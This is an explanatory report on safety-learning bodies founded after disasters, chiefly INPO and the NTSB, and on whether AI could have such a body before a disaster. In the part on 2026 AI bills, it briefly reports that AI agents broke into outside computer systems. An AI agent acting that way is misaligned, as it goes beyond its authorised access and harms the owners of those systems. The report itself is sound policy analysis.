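# Learning institutions created after disasters, and whether AI could have them before one

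## What is a standing learning institution?

A learning institution is a permanent body whose main task is to find out why things go wrong in a field and to spread the lessons. Most well-known examples are in transport, nuclear power and the chemical industry, and most have a disaster in their history. Instead of founding such a body after a disaster, a legislature can pass a rule against the cause of that disaster, or a government can appoint a commission of inquiry, a temporary panel that investigates one disaster, reports and dissolves.

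Britain did all three after the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing 193 people. The ship had sailed with its bow doors open, so new rules required ferries to carry indicators on the bridge that show whether the doors are shut. A judge, Mr Justice Sheen, led an inquiry into the sinking. According to Trinity House, the lighthouse authority for England and Wales, the inquiry recommended that a body "wholly separate from the Department" of Transport carry out future investigations. That body, the Marine Accident Investigation Branch, opened in 1989, according to its *25 years making the seas safer* (2014). The door indicators guard against little beyond a repeat of 1987, while the branch still investigates new accidents of many kinds. Its recent reports include one on the Bayesian, a sailing yacht that sank off Sicily, killing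 seven people.

### Four tests

In this report, a learning institution is a permanent body that has its own access to evidence, keeps learning separate from punishment, and produces findings that someone must respond to.

Permanence means that staff and records stay in place between accidents, which is hard to arrange. Greene (2025), who helped create and run a US board for cyber incidents, writes in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* that its members could return to their day jobs between reviews, but the support staff needed work to do. He recommends the practice of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US body that investigates transport accidents, whose staff spend quiet periods following up old recommendations, analysing accident trends and training people.

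Investigators need evidence beyond the account that the firm involved chooses to give. Their access to it can come from a legal power to summon witnesses, a membership agreement that lets inspectors into the site, or a promise of confidentiality that people believe.

Learning institutions vary in how separate they are from punishment. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (2015), which covers Britain's railways, says it investigates to improve safety, "never for the purpose of apportioning blame". The NTSB is slightly less separate, since it also hears appeals from pilots and mariners against penalties that other agencies have imposed, though it does not bring those cases itself.

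Investigation boards issue safety recommendations, which are proposed changes addressed to a named recipient, such as an airline or a regulator. The recipient need not accept a recommendation, but its reply goes on the record, and the board counts how many recommendations are carried out. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, by August 2024 the board had issued more than 15,500 recommendations and closed over 12,700 of them, and recipients had carried out 82 percent of the closed ones. That figure measures how often recipients took the board's advice, not whether the advice prevented accidents.

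A regulator easily passes three of these tests but fails the one on separation. In 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and others to report their own errors and offered them a limited waiver of discipline. Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* recounts that people in aviation were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to take the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976 and processed more than 338,000 reports in its first twenty years without breaching any reporter's confidentiality, according to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996). Reynard directed the system, so he is not a neutral source, and the FAA's own scheme ran too briefly for a fair comparison. Still, the FAA gave up the job voluntarily, which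 agencies seldom do without a reason.

A second difficulty is that regulators may have helped cause an accident. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because the department ran and regulated much of the system whose faults an accident might expose. Britain's railways now divide the work in a similar way. *Ladbroke Grove* (2024), by the current rail regulator, ORR, describes three separate bodies for setting standards, investigating accidents and regulating.

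A commission of inquiry may have excellent access and no power to punish, but it is not permanent. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, President Carter appointed twelve people under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. According to Nuclear News (2022), they were told to investigate the causes and consequences of that accident. Their remit did not cover later accidents, and once such a panel dissolves, it cannot check what happened to its advice. It can recommend a successor to do so, as Sheen did.

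An incident database is permanent and carries no punishment, but it holds only what other people send. If a company's report leaves out the cause, so does the entry, and nobody has to reply to an entry. NASA's system also includes a database, but its analysts read each report and can telephone the reporter with questions before they remove the names. Two 2026 Senate bills on artificial intelligence differ in the same way. The stated aim of Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is better "tracking and processing" of AI security and safety incidents, and tracking alone would amount to a database. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's bill, which would create a five-member board that could subpoena witnesses and would not assign legal fault.

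### Three forms

An operator institute is a body that the firms in an industry fund to inspect and rate them. The model is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US electric utilities founded after Three Mile Island. Its staff search member plants' operating records for precursors of accidents, warn other members and evaluate each plant, according to *Overview of INPO and its programs*. Its founders thought that regulation had led them to aim too low. William S. Lee, the first chairman, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in March 1980 that the utilities "had equated safety with compliance with regulation" and had since learned that this was a mistake (*Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, NRC transcript, 1980). Membership is voluntary, but *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's present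 chair, Ho Nieh, as saying that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does similar work across borders.

An investigation board is a public body that investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate or punish. Some boards, such as the British rail and marine branches, cover one mode of transport. The NTSB covers every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant events on rail, road, water and pipelines. Even a small board can produce a lot of work. In its first twenty years, the British rail branch sent out investigators 777 times and published 427 reports with 1,891 recommendations, according to RailUK's *Rail Accident Investigation Branch marks two decades improving railway safety*.

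A confidential reporting system is a channel through which people report errors and close calls with some protection from penalty. In NASA's system, staff must pass on any report of a crime or an actual accident, with the reporter's name attached, to the Department of Justice or the NTSB. This form is the weakest on the test of answered findings when it stands alone. NASA can alert an airport to a confusing taxiway sign, but it cannot require anyone to repaint it, so the system depends on a regulator and an investigation board working alongside it.

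### Near misses and focusing events

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. People in aviation more often use the broader term "incident", which Mola defines as any event short of an accident "that affects or could affect safe operations". Reynard argues for studying such events because accidents have several weaknesses as evidence. They are rare, so investigators have few to compare. The pilots often die, and those who survive have lawyers and can be ruined by admitting an error. Near misses are far more common, their witnesses survive, and they usually carry no liability. Human error, often the reporter's own, played a part in more than 70 percent of the reports that NASA had received by the mid-1990s.

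A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem at the top of the political agenda. Near misses seldom qualify, since few people outside the industry hear of them. NASA's system grew out of a near miss and a focusing event six weeks later. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early in cloud on its way into Dulles Airport near Washington and struck a Virginia mountain, killing everyone on board. The NTSB blamed a chart that showed the altitude restrictions poorly, as well as confusion over the wording of air traffic instructions. It also learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same crash at the same spot in October. The crew had reported it through an anonymous programme that United had recently started. United had then warned its other pilots and notified the FAA, but there was no accepted way of getting the warning to TWA.

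Before the crash, people already had the information that could have prevented it, and they had understood it and passed it on. The national system for sharing such information came only afterwards, even though aviation had experimented with incident reporting since the early 1940s.

### The bodies and their disasters

The table lists nine bodies in the order they began work. "Weak" marks cases where the link to a disaster is loose or disputable.

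| Body | Event usually credited | Year of event | Began work | Form | Still exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board (US) | No single event (weak) | – | 1967 | Investigation board | Yes |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (US) | Crash of TWA Flight 514 | 1974 | 1976 | Confidential reporting system | Yes |
| INPO (US) | Three Mile Island | 1979 | 1979–80 | Operator institute | Yes |
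| WANO (international) | Chernobyl | 1986 | 1989 | Operator institute | Yes |
| Marine Accident Investigation Branch (UK) | Herald of Free Enterprise | 1987 | 1989 | Investigation board | Yes |
| Chemical Safety Board (US) | Bhopal gas leak (weak) | 1984 | 1998 | Investigation board | Operating in 2026; White House seeks closure |
| Dutch Safety Board | Enschede fireworks explosion; Volendam café fire | 2000; 2001 | 2005 | Investigation board | Yes |
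| Rail Accident Investigation Branch (UK) | Ladbroke Grove train collision | 1999 | 2005 | Investigation board | Yes |
| Cyber Safety Review Board (US) | SolarWinds espionage campaign (weak) | 2020 | 2022 | Investigation board, advisory only | Dormant; administration dismissed its members in January 2025 |

The fourth column gives the year each body started operating, which can be long after the decision to found it. Parliament legislated for the rail branch in 2003, and its investigators started work on 17 October 2005, six years after the collision that killed 31 people at Ladbroke Grove in west London. Congress authorised the U.S. Chemical Safety Board in 1990, and by the board's own account it opened in January 1998. INPO was much quicker. Lee traced the idea for it to April and May 1979, within about two months of the accident and well before the Kemeny commission reported. Selby, in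 *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, credits the idea to an industry committee. By March 1980 INPO had formed two teams for trial evaluations of plants.

The NTSB is the clearest case of a body without a founding disaster. It traces back to a 1926 law that told the Department of Commerce to investigate aircraft accidents, and it opened in 1967 because Congress was gathering transport agencies into one department. Its first 185 staff came from an existing bureau, according to State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*. In its account of itself, the Chemical Safety Board mentions a clean-air law and the example of the NTSB, but no accident. That law came six years after the 1984 gas leak from a pesticide plant that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, although people often link the two. President Biden ordered the creation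 of the Cyber Safety Review Board five months after the discovery of SolarWinds, a Russian operation against US government networks, but the board's first review concerned a different problem, a flaw in the widely used Log4j software. The Dutch case is mixed. Two disasters within eight months prompted the country to create its board, but it already had a transport safety board, whose chairman had long campaigned for something broader.

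Almost as many institutions on the list copied an earlier one as followed a disaster. In the following cases, a disaster prompted the new institution, but the design already existed. Lord Cullen, who led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, recommended a rail equivalent of the bodies Britain already had for air and sea. World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* notes that WANO took many of its programmes from INPO. Congress designed the Chemical Safety Board with the NTSB in mind, and the drafters of the cyber board also drew loosely on the NTSB.

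The table cannot show how much the disasters mattered to the creation of these institutions, because it includes only disasters that led to a standing institution and omits the many that led to a rule, a commission or nothing. Several of the origin stories also come from the institutions' own anniversary notices, where a founding disaster makes a better story than decades of administrative changes.

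Congress is now considering such bodies for AI without an event on the scale of Chernobyl or Ladbroke Grove. Markey's bill followed a run of cases in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. A second proposal, reported in November 2026 in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026), came amid a series of technology outages. Whether bills like these can succeed after smaller events depends on whether a disaster is necessary or only the usual occasion for creating such bodies, which the nine histories leave open.

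## How does INPO work, and why do utilities submit to it?

Membership of INPO is voluntary, but every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs. These companies let INPO's teams watch their control rooms, accept a grade from one to five, and send their chief executives to a meeting where the executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's.

### From the accident to the institute

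On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island's second reactor. Cooling water escaped through it, the operators misjudged how much was left and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. In *Three Mile Island*, the NRC's historian, Walker (2004), attributes the crisis to mistakes, oversights and misjudgments, but adds that the plant did not release enough radiation to seriously threaten its neighbours' health. The utilities' own analysts found roughly two dozen contributing factors. According to Selby, who headed a Michigan utility, the reactor would have escaped damage if almost any one of them had been slightly different.

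About eighteen months before Three Mile Island, in 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had essentially the same failure. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about nuclear regulation, recounts that the shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, went against his training, worked out what was happening and prevented any damage to the reactor. Nobody passed the lesson to the crew at Three Mile Island, who in Devanney's view needed only to isolate the stuck valve. Aviation had similarly failed to pass on a warning before the TWA crash of 1974.

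In April 1979 the utilities' trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, quickly set up an oversight committee of eight senior executives. A second committee, under the Atomic Industrial Forum, a nuclear trade body, recommended a permanent institute to deal with problems in plant operation. The oversight committee then appointed a steering group to build it, led by William S. Lee of Duke Power and A. J. Pfister of Salt River Project, an Arizona utility.

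Four industry groups announced the plan on 28 June, according to a memo to the NRC's commissioners, *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives* (Mattson, 1979). When Mattson, who led the NRC's review of the accident's lessons, met the planners in August, they had no director, board or site. They expected to open by January 1980 with about 200 staff, and they still had to convince the heads of some 250 utilities that the institute would be useful. On 5 September, Loftness (1979), who worked for the utilities' research institute, sent the NRC's chairman a draft paper on the idea and told him that Lee would brief the NRC's safety advisers the next day.

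According to documents from 1979, the industry announced INPO in June, the Kemeny commission reported at the end of October, and INPO formally came into being in December. INPO's *Our history* also gives the December date and describes the institute's establishment as a response to the commission's recommendations. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says INPO was incorporated before the commission published, but it also places the commission's report at the end of the year, which may explain the discrepancy.

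The presidential commission therefore did not give the utilities the idea, but it probably made the idea harder to drop. It was examining their conduct while they planned, and Selby told an audience that autumn that nuclear power was "on trial, probably for its life". INPO gives a more careful account in its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, where it writes that the commission "helped to influence" the industry's decision. INPO's trial evaluations soon gave way to regular ones, and by the end of 1984 it had evaluated one Pennsylvania plant, Peach Bottom, four times.

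### What an evaluation team does

INPO now has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, most of it from dues. That averages $5 million a member, though companies with more plants pay more. About 375 people work there, including about 70 on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. INPO also expected to borrow around 650 people from member companies for short assignments in 2025. A maintenance manager who visits another plant with a review team knows where another maintenance manager would cut corners, and also sees how a different plant does the job. By 2010 about 13,000 people had served as reviewers, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

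The teams judge a plant against INPO's performance objectives and criteria, which are written standards covering 15 areas of plant work. INPO writes them with its members and with WANO, so plants know in advance what they will be judged on. James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO, calls them an "open book quiz" in his slides, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015). The standards are stricter than federal rules, and INPO makes no allowance for a company's circumstances. If a union agreement stands in the way of a standard, INPO expects the company to resolve the conflict.

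A full review brings 18 to 25 people to a plant. It also counts as a WANO peer review, which spares the plant a second inspection. Before the main visit, INPO analyses the plant's data and sends observers during a refuelling shutdown or another busy period, when weaknesses are more likely to show. On site, the team watches people at work in operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry, training and several other departments. It puts operating crews through simulated emergencies. It also assesses how managers lead and whether plant staff put safety first, which are harder to measure than equipment faults. A visit usually lasts two weeks, according to Reliabilityweb.

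INPO's field notes from Peach Bottom in 1985 show how its evaluators record problems. One evaluator wrote down an objective (managers should monitor and assess the station's activities), a finding (managers and supervisors were not involved enough in watching and coaching their staff), and a recommendation that they spend more time observing the work. Other notes list examples the team had seen. The company's chief executive hears the results in person at an exit meeting, where the team often adds impressions it cannot fully document, hoping the company will act before the plant's performance suffers. Plant managers reply in writing with what they intend to do, and INPO later checks that they have done it.

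About two years after a full review, a smaller team visits. It can be as few as four people for a well-run plant, one of them from another company, while a struggling plant gets more. INPO also reviews each company's head office every six years, because it has found that weak plants often have weak headquarters. Since 2014 it has monitored plants between visits. Each INPO official assigned to this follows about six plants, checks their operating data for early signs of decline and sends their managers a summary twice a quarter.

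### Grades and what follows a bad one

INPO gives each plant an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grades, but according to Reliabilityweb, the utilities' chief executives see a ranking of performers from best to worst in a closed session at INPO's annual conference. The head of the worst-ranked company sits among the peers whose opinion matters most to him and whose businesses an accident at his plant would damage.

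A plant with poor results gets more visits, closer monitoring and, in serious cases, a recovery plan that it must follow. If the company does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. INPO can also summon the company before its own board, which consists almost entirely of other utilities' leaders. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. According to INPO's chapter for the NRC, all licensed companies have been members continuously, so INPO has apparently never suspended one.

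INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but Ellis told the commission on the 2010 Gulf oil spill that in its first fifteen years the institute persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay starting them until they had fixed particular safety problems. In *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, Wallace (2011) draws on his career as a utility executive and recalls that some members challenged INPO during its first five years. Senior executives then reviewed the institute and gave it more authority, though they could easily have reduced it.

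### Event reports and training

INPO's event programme most directly addresses the failure to pass on the Davis-Besse warning. Members must send INPO a first record of the most urgent events within six working days, and a full record of ordinary ones within 90 days. INPO's analysts screen each record and decide whether other plants need to know. They issue reports to the industry at four levels. Levels 3 and 4 inform members about events and trends. Levels 1 and 2 carry recommendations. Every member must act on these, unlike an investigation board's recommendations, and evaluators check at the next visit whether the action worked.

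These checks matter because a plant can ignore a warning. In March 1986, operators at Peach Bottom mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar events had already happened at other plants, and the following month INPO's president, Zack Pate, went to Philadelphia to complain that the company that ran the plant had not trained its operators on those earlier events.

The analysts also look for patterns that staff at a single plant would not notice. The number of scrams, or sudden reactor shutdowns, rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. INPO traced the equipment failures behind the rise to four systems, including the main transformers and the pumps and pipes that feed water to the plant. It concluded that both suppliers and plants had to make changes.

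INPO's other programme concerns training, which the accident had shown to be poor. An accrediting board independent of INPO's management examines the plants' training programmes and renews their accreditation every six years. It can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC has its own legal requirements for training and recognises the value of the board's work in meeting them. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. A poor accreditation result can therefore lead to trouble with the NRC.

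### Why competitors accept it

The utilities' fear that an accident at one plant would hurt them all best explains why they founded INPO. Insurance better explains why all of them joined, and the NRC's power to close plants explains why the most stubborn members eventually change.

The best-known name for the idea of shared fate comes from the political scientist Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). According to Reliabilityweb's summary, the industry's leaders came to believe that a disaster at one plant would seriously harm every other company with a reactor. The aftermath of Three Mile Island gave them reason to believe this. Wallace counts 100 new plants cancelled after the accident and no new licence for 32 years, although rising costs and weak demand for electricity also contributed to many of the cancellations. According to a tribute to Lee published by the National Academies,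 politicians were calling for plants to close, and he argued for learning from the accident instead. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the oil spill commission reached a similar view of INPO's origins three decades later, concluding that an industry's reputation depends on its worst performers.

Shared fate only partly explains why utilities submit to INPO. It gives each company a strong reason to want the others inspected but much less reason to welcome inspectors itself, since it would do best if all the others submitted and it avoided the trouble. The early challenges that Wallace describes came when memories of the accident were fresh, so even then a common interest did not guarantee obedience.

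Some writers put more weight on mutual liability, under which one firm's accident costs all the others money. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States, works this way. Reddy, in an essay on insurance and safety, explains that each operator must buy as much private insurance as the market offers. If the damage from an accident exceeds that cover, every licensed operator pays a further premium. If 100 reactors shared such a bill equally, a company with one reactor would pay one percent of it, wherever the accident happened and however well the company ran its own plant. The company therefore has a good reason to help pay for inspections of the other 99 reactors.

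Devanney calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" and thinks the utilities founded INPO once they understood it. Reddy also treats it as part of the reason they did. The logic is sound, but neither writer gives evidence from 1979 that the founders reasoned this way. The law was in force before the accident and had not led to an institute. The papers from that year are about a different insurance problem. Three Mile Island had done little harm to the public but enormous financial harm to its owners, and the utilities wanted a new mutual plan to cover such costs. Mattson noted that a company would probably have to join INPO to take part in the plan. Selby expected this condition to be enough to bring the whole industry into a voluntary body.

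A mutual insurer is also a form of mutual liability, since its customers own it and pay for one another's claims. By November 1984 the utilities' collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), was asking for INPO's evaluation reports as a condition of cover. INPO says its results affect members' insurance rates, and Wallace adds that they affect how much cover a company can get. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance. None of them says how much rates differ between a good grade and a bad one, so the threat of having no cover may well matter more than the price.

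INPO membership may also pay for itself. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs roughly $10 million, about twice the average member's yearly dues. A company with several reactors could therefore recover its dues if INPO's advice prevented one scram a year.

The regulator, the NRC, also gives utilities a reason to heed INPO. INPO can only persuade a company to close a plant, but a company that ignores its private warning risks having inspectors from the NRC, which can order a closure, find the same problem. William Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, thought that a similar body for drilling would have to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

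Ellis gives some reasons more specific to nuclear power. The industry had one strong leader in Lee, who chaired INPO until 1982 according to UNC Charlotte's *Biography of William States Lee III*, and it made membership mandatory in practice through an ultimatum. Utilities mostly served separate regions, so they seldom competed for customers, and they used essentially the same technology and had few commercial secrets to protect. These conditions made inspection by rivals much easier to accept, though they didn't give companies a motive to accept it. Ellis subtitled his talk with the question of why the model cannot be replicated.

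### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant shows unusually well how INPO dealt with a difficult member, because a letter INPO had marked private and confidential ended up in the NRC's files. Pate wrote it on 11 January 1988 to the chairman of a committee of directors at Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. Austin, the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January (Austin 1988).

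Pate's account begins in December 1984, when an INPO team found that the plant's performance was declining and told the company's two most senior executives that managers were unwilling to confront or correct poor work. INPO brought the next evaluation forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5, which it labelled "marginal". Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were unacceptably low. The executives were so defensive at the exit meeting in January 1986 that he sent another letter. A small team returned in April to check progress and found more problems with the operators. INPO evaluated the plant again in October 1986, saw improvement in some areas and raised the grade to 4.

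The NRC was pressing the company at the same time. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of errors by licensed operators, and the agency's executive director raised the operators' complacency with the company's chief executive, according to a later NRC account. The NRC's chairman repeated the concern to the chief executive in a private meeting that November.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, explains that investigators had first confirmed reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired in late 1986 to make the operators more professional. The engineers had first told the company's managers, without success. Pate does not claim that any INPO team had caught an operator asleep,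 and INPO had raised the plant's grade less than six months before the shutdown. Its evaluators had correctly identified weak supervision but had missed how bad the result was.

After the shutdown, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise the company. In August, Pate told the directors' committee that the company's basic approach to running its reactors had not changed. A new evaluation in September returned the plant's rating to 5. When INPO's team presented its findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why the team was telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised.

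In December the company refused to show INPO the files from its internal investigation. Pate insisted, and an INPO manager read a seven-inch stack of interview notes at the company's headquarters. Witnesses said that everyone in the control room had once been asleep and that at other times it had too few staff. Operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights there.

In his letter, Pate held head office mainly responsible. He wrote that the company had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager from their jobs, but that apparently nobody in the corporate organisation had been held accountable for the failure. He called the operators' conduct an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. In separate correspondence he asked the chief executive to share the letter with the plant's insurer, NEIL, the utilities that co-owned the plant, and the leaders of its regulator,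 the NRC.

Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues and that senior management accepted full responsibility. He resigned on 3 February, five days after forwarding it. Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group, says he resigned after INPO's unusually critical report was published. A letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) shows that by August the company also had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette. That month the NRC imposed a fine of $1.25 million, the largest in its history. Three other utilities had to pay part of it because they were co-owners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

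INPO helped to remove Philadelphia Electric's leaders, but it does not deserve all the credit. It had warned them privately for more than two years before the shutdown, yet they left only after the plant had been idle for ten months under an NRC order and INPO's criticism had become public. The company had as much at stake in the industry's fate as any other utility, and its executives knew what their peers thought of them. Its insurer, NEIL, had had an arrangement to receive INPO's evaluations since 1984, but Pate's detailed chronology includes no action by NEIL. Of all these pressures on the company, only the NRC's order stopped the reactors.

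### Secret reports

INPO's members may not distribute its reports outside their companies, and INPO asks them to keep its documents out of lawsuits. People who live near a reactor can read the NRC's inspection findings but not the grade the industry gave the plant. Critics could reasonably object that the industry is grading itself in private.

The objection is stronger because the NRC relies on some of that work. It uses operating data that INPO collects and accepts INPO's system for accrediting training. In 1988 the NRC declined to hold hearings into the origins of Peach Bottom's problems, in part because INPO's report had already covered them. The public could at least read that report. Camacho reports that in 2026 the NRC is planning fewer inspections, and that its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended the plan by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Much of the best evidence about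 that culture is in reports the public cannot see.

INPO replies that its evaluations depend on workers and managers speaking frankly about their own mistakes. They will do so if they trust INPO to use the information privately and constructively, but will stop if outsiders can use it against them. INPO also points to its formal agreement with the NRC. NRC staff can observe some evaluations if the member company agrees, and the two bodies share selected data. When INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules, it tells the company to report it and makes sure the NRC finds out if the company does not.

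This argument is convincing for protecting what people say in interviews, but less so for the grades, which INPO could publish without naming witnesses. Managers might then put more effort into disputing a grade than into fixing the plant, though. Peach Bottom does not settle whether INPO should publish its grades. INPO gathered years of evidence there through confidential visits, and executives lost their jobs only once others could read it. Publicity about INPO's findings would not have made the regulator more open either. The Pennsylvania official who wrote to the NRC in September 1988 was complaining about what appeared to be several secret meetings between the NRC and the company.

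Devanney criticizes INPO from the opposite side. He thinks it is far better at its job than the NRC, but that its monopoly has made it bloated and obsessed with paperwork. He also thinks the big utilities that control it have little interest in welcoming new competitors. He would instead have insurers choose among competing inspection firms. He offers little evidence for his claims about INPO's motives, but a newcomer with a small reactor and a small staff might well share his worry.

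### The reactor start-ups of 2026

Dozens of companies now want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States, and many come from Silicon Valley rather than the electricity industry. The Department of Energy chose nine companies' projects for a pilot programme, for which the president set a target of sustaining nuclear reactions by 4 July 2026. When Camacho asked about INPO in April, only one of the nine, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

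Among the other companies, Oklo told Camacho that it hoped to join INPO as early as this year. Aalo Atomics thought it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors, and it questioned how well INPO's methods would suit such reactors. Deep Fission and Last Energy left the possibility open. Two companies replied without saying whether they planned to join, and two did not reply.

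INPO acknowledges that it grew up around large conventional reactors. It has set up an advisory committee that lets newcomers influence how it works with them, and Place told Camacho that it had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and begun talks with another five. Its supplier programme already has 11 members, including several younger firms. The newcomers' hesitation is also less serious than a utility leaving INPO would be, since many of them have only designs on paper and will not run a plant for years.

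Even so, sharing a danger with the rest of the industry was apparently not enough to make the start-ups join INPO. A newcomer is at least as exposed to someone else's accident as an established utility. The Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011 halted what many people had expected to be a revival of nuclear construction in the United States, and a company that has yet to sell its first reactor would find it hard to survive another such halt. But the utilities joined just after they had watched one accident threaten their whole industry, and when an insurance plan was likely to require membership. The start-ups' founders have not had that experience. Morris, the former NRC official, observes that newcomers have also not seen INPO make a plant more reliable, so they are more likely to regard it as red tape.

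Pressure from insurers may still reach the start-ups. Insurers use INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge, and a company with fuel in a reactor needs insurance far more urgently than one that has only a design.

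## How do investigation boards and reporting systems work?

INPO keeps its grades secret, and its members must act on its most serious warnings. The NTSB publishes nearly all its evidence but cannot make anyone act on its findings. NASA's reporting system has even less power, yet pilots report mistakes to it that they might hide from their employer or the regulator.

### From 1926 to 1974

Only one of the main steps in the NTSB's history clearly fits the pattern of a crash followed by a more independent investigator, and the president reversed that step within two years.

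The US federal government began investigating air crashes under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, eleven years after Britain appointed its first air accident investigator. Aircraft makers and airlines had lobbied for the Act because they thought customers and insurers would trust flying more under federal rules; no single crash prompted it. The Act made the Department of Commerce responsible for encouraging aviation, licensing pilots, running navigation aids and investigating crashes, so the department had to investigate itself when a navigation aid contributed to a crash.

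In May 1935 a TWA airliner crashed in fog in Missouri, killing several people, including Bronson Cutting, a US senator from New Mexico. Commerce Department investigators put the blame mainly on the airline. A Senate committee then held its own inquiry and blamed the department, including its radio navigation aids. In 1938 Congress created a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents independently of the officials who ran and regulated the airways.

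In 1940 President Roosevelt abolished the Air Safety Board in a reorganisation and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote safety rules and decided which airlines could fly which routes. The pilots' union objected, but US airlines had gone more than a year without a fatal crash, so the Air Safety Board's defenders had no recent disaster to point to. Two months after the abolition, an airliner crashed at Lovettsville, Virginia, killing 25 people, including another senator. The crash came too soon after the reorganisation to be blamed on it. The brief history in NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* skips from 1926 to 1940, and leaving out the Air Safety Board makes the path to independence look smoother than it was.

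After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress created a stronger regulator, the agency that became the FAA. It did not bring back an independent investigator, and left investigations with the Civil Aeronautics Board. The NTSB came out of a merger of transport agencies in 1967, and no particular crash prompted it. The new board reached its own findings but was part of the Department of Transportation and relied on the department for administrative support.

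The last step, the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, is harder to classify as a response to a disaster. In June 1972 a DC-10 lost a cargo door over Windsor, Ontario, and landed safely. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but the FAA did not order them and accepted the manufacturer's promise to fix the doors. In March 1974 the same kind of door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. The affair embarrassed the FAA and probably helped the bill pass later that year, but the reason Congress gave was that it wanted an investigator "totally separate and independent" of every other agency. The crash of TWA Flight 514 came too late to have prompted the Act, which President Ford signed a month afterward.

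The 1974 Act also required the board to evaluate how well other government agencies keep transport safe, according to NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). It did not let the board write rules. The Department of Commerce had once written rules and then had to judge them itself after a crash.

### Companies inside the investigation

The NTSB had 416 employees in September 2025, and it takes on more than 1,300 new accidents and incidents in the United States each year. It cannot employ an expert on every engine, cockpit display and signalling system, so it brings in outside experts through what it calls the party system. The investigator in charge invites organisations that can supply technical experts and whose staff, products or activities played a part in the accident. These are usually the manufacturer, the airline and the unions. In aviation cases the FAA takes part by right.

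The experts gather facts in groups, each led by an NTSB employee and covering one subject, such as engines or air traffic control. The board formed 13 groups for the 2025 collision near Washington, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026), an article for the US pilots' union. Afterwards each party can tell the board in writing what it thinks caused the accident, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board members vote on it. The rules keep out lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents people claiming damages.

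The companies that help to find the cause of an accident have a conflict of interest, because they are often the ones that victims' families will sue. They see the evidence before the families do, and their engineers may be the only people who know which questions to ask. In the late 1990s, the NTSB hired the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to review its methods. RAND warned that this conflict could compromise investigations and urged the board to draw more on independent experts.

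Parties to an investigation watch one another, since an airline has no reason to let a manufacturer shift the blame to its pilots. The NTSB can also expel a party or restrict its access. It removed Tesla from a car crash investigation in 2018 after the company released information about the crash, and in 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative material for a similar reason.

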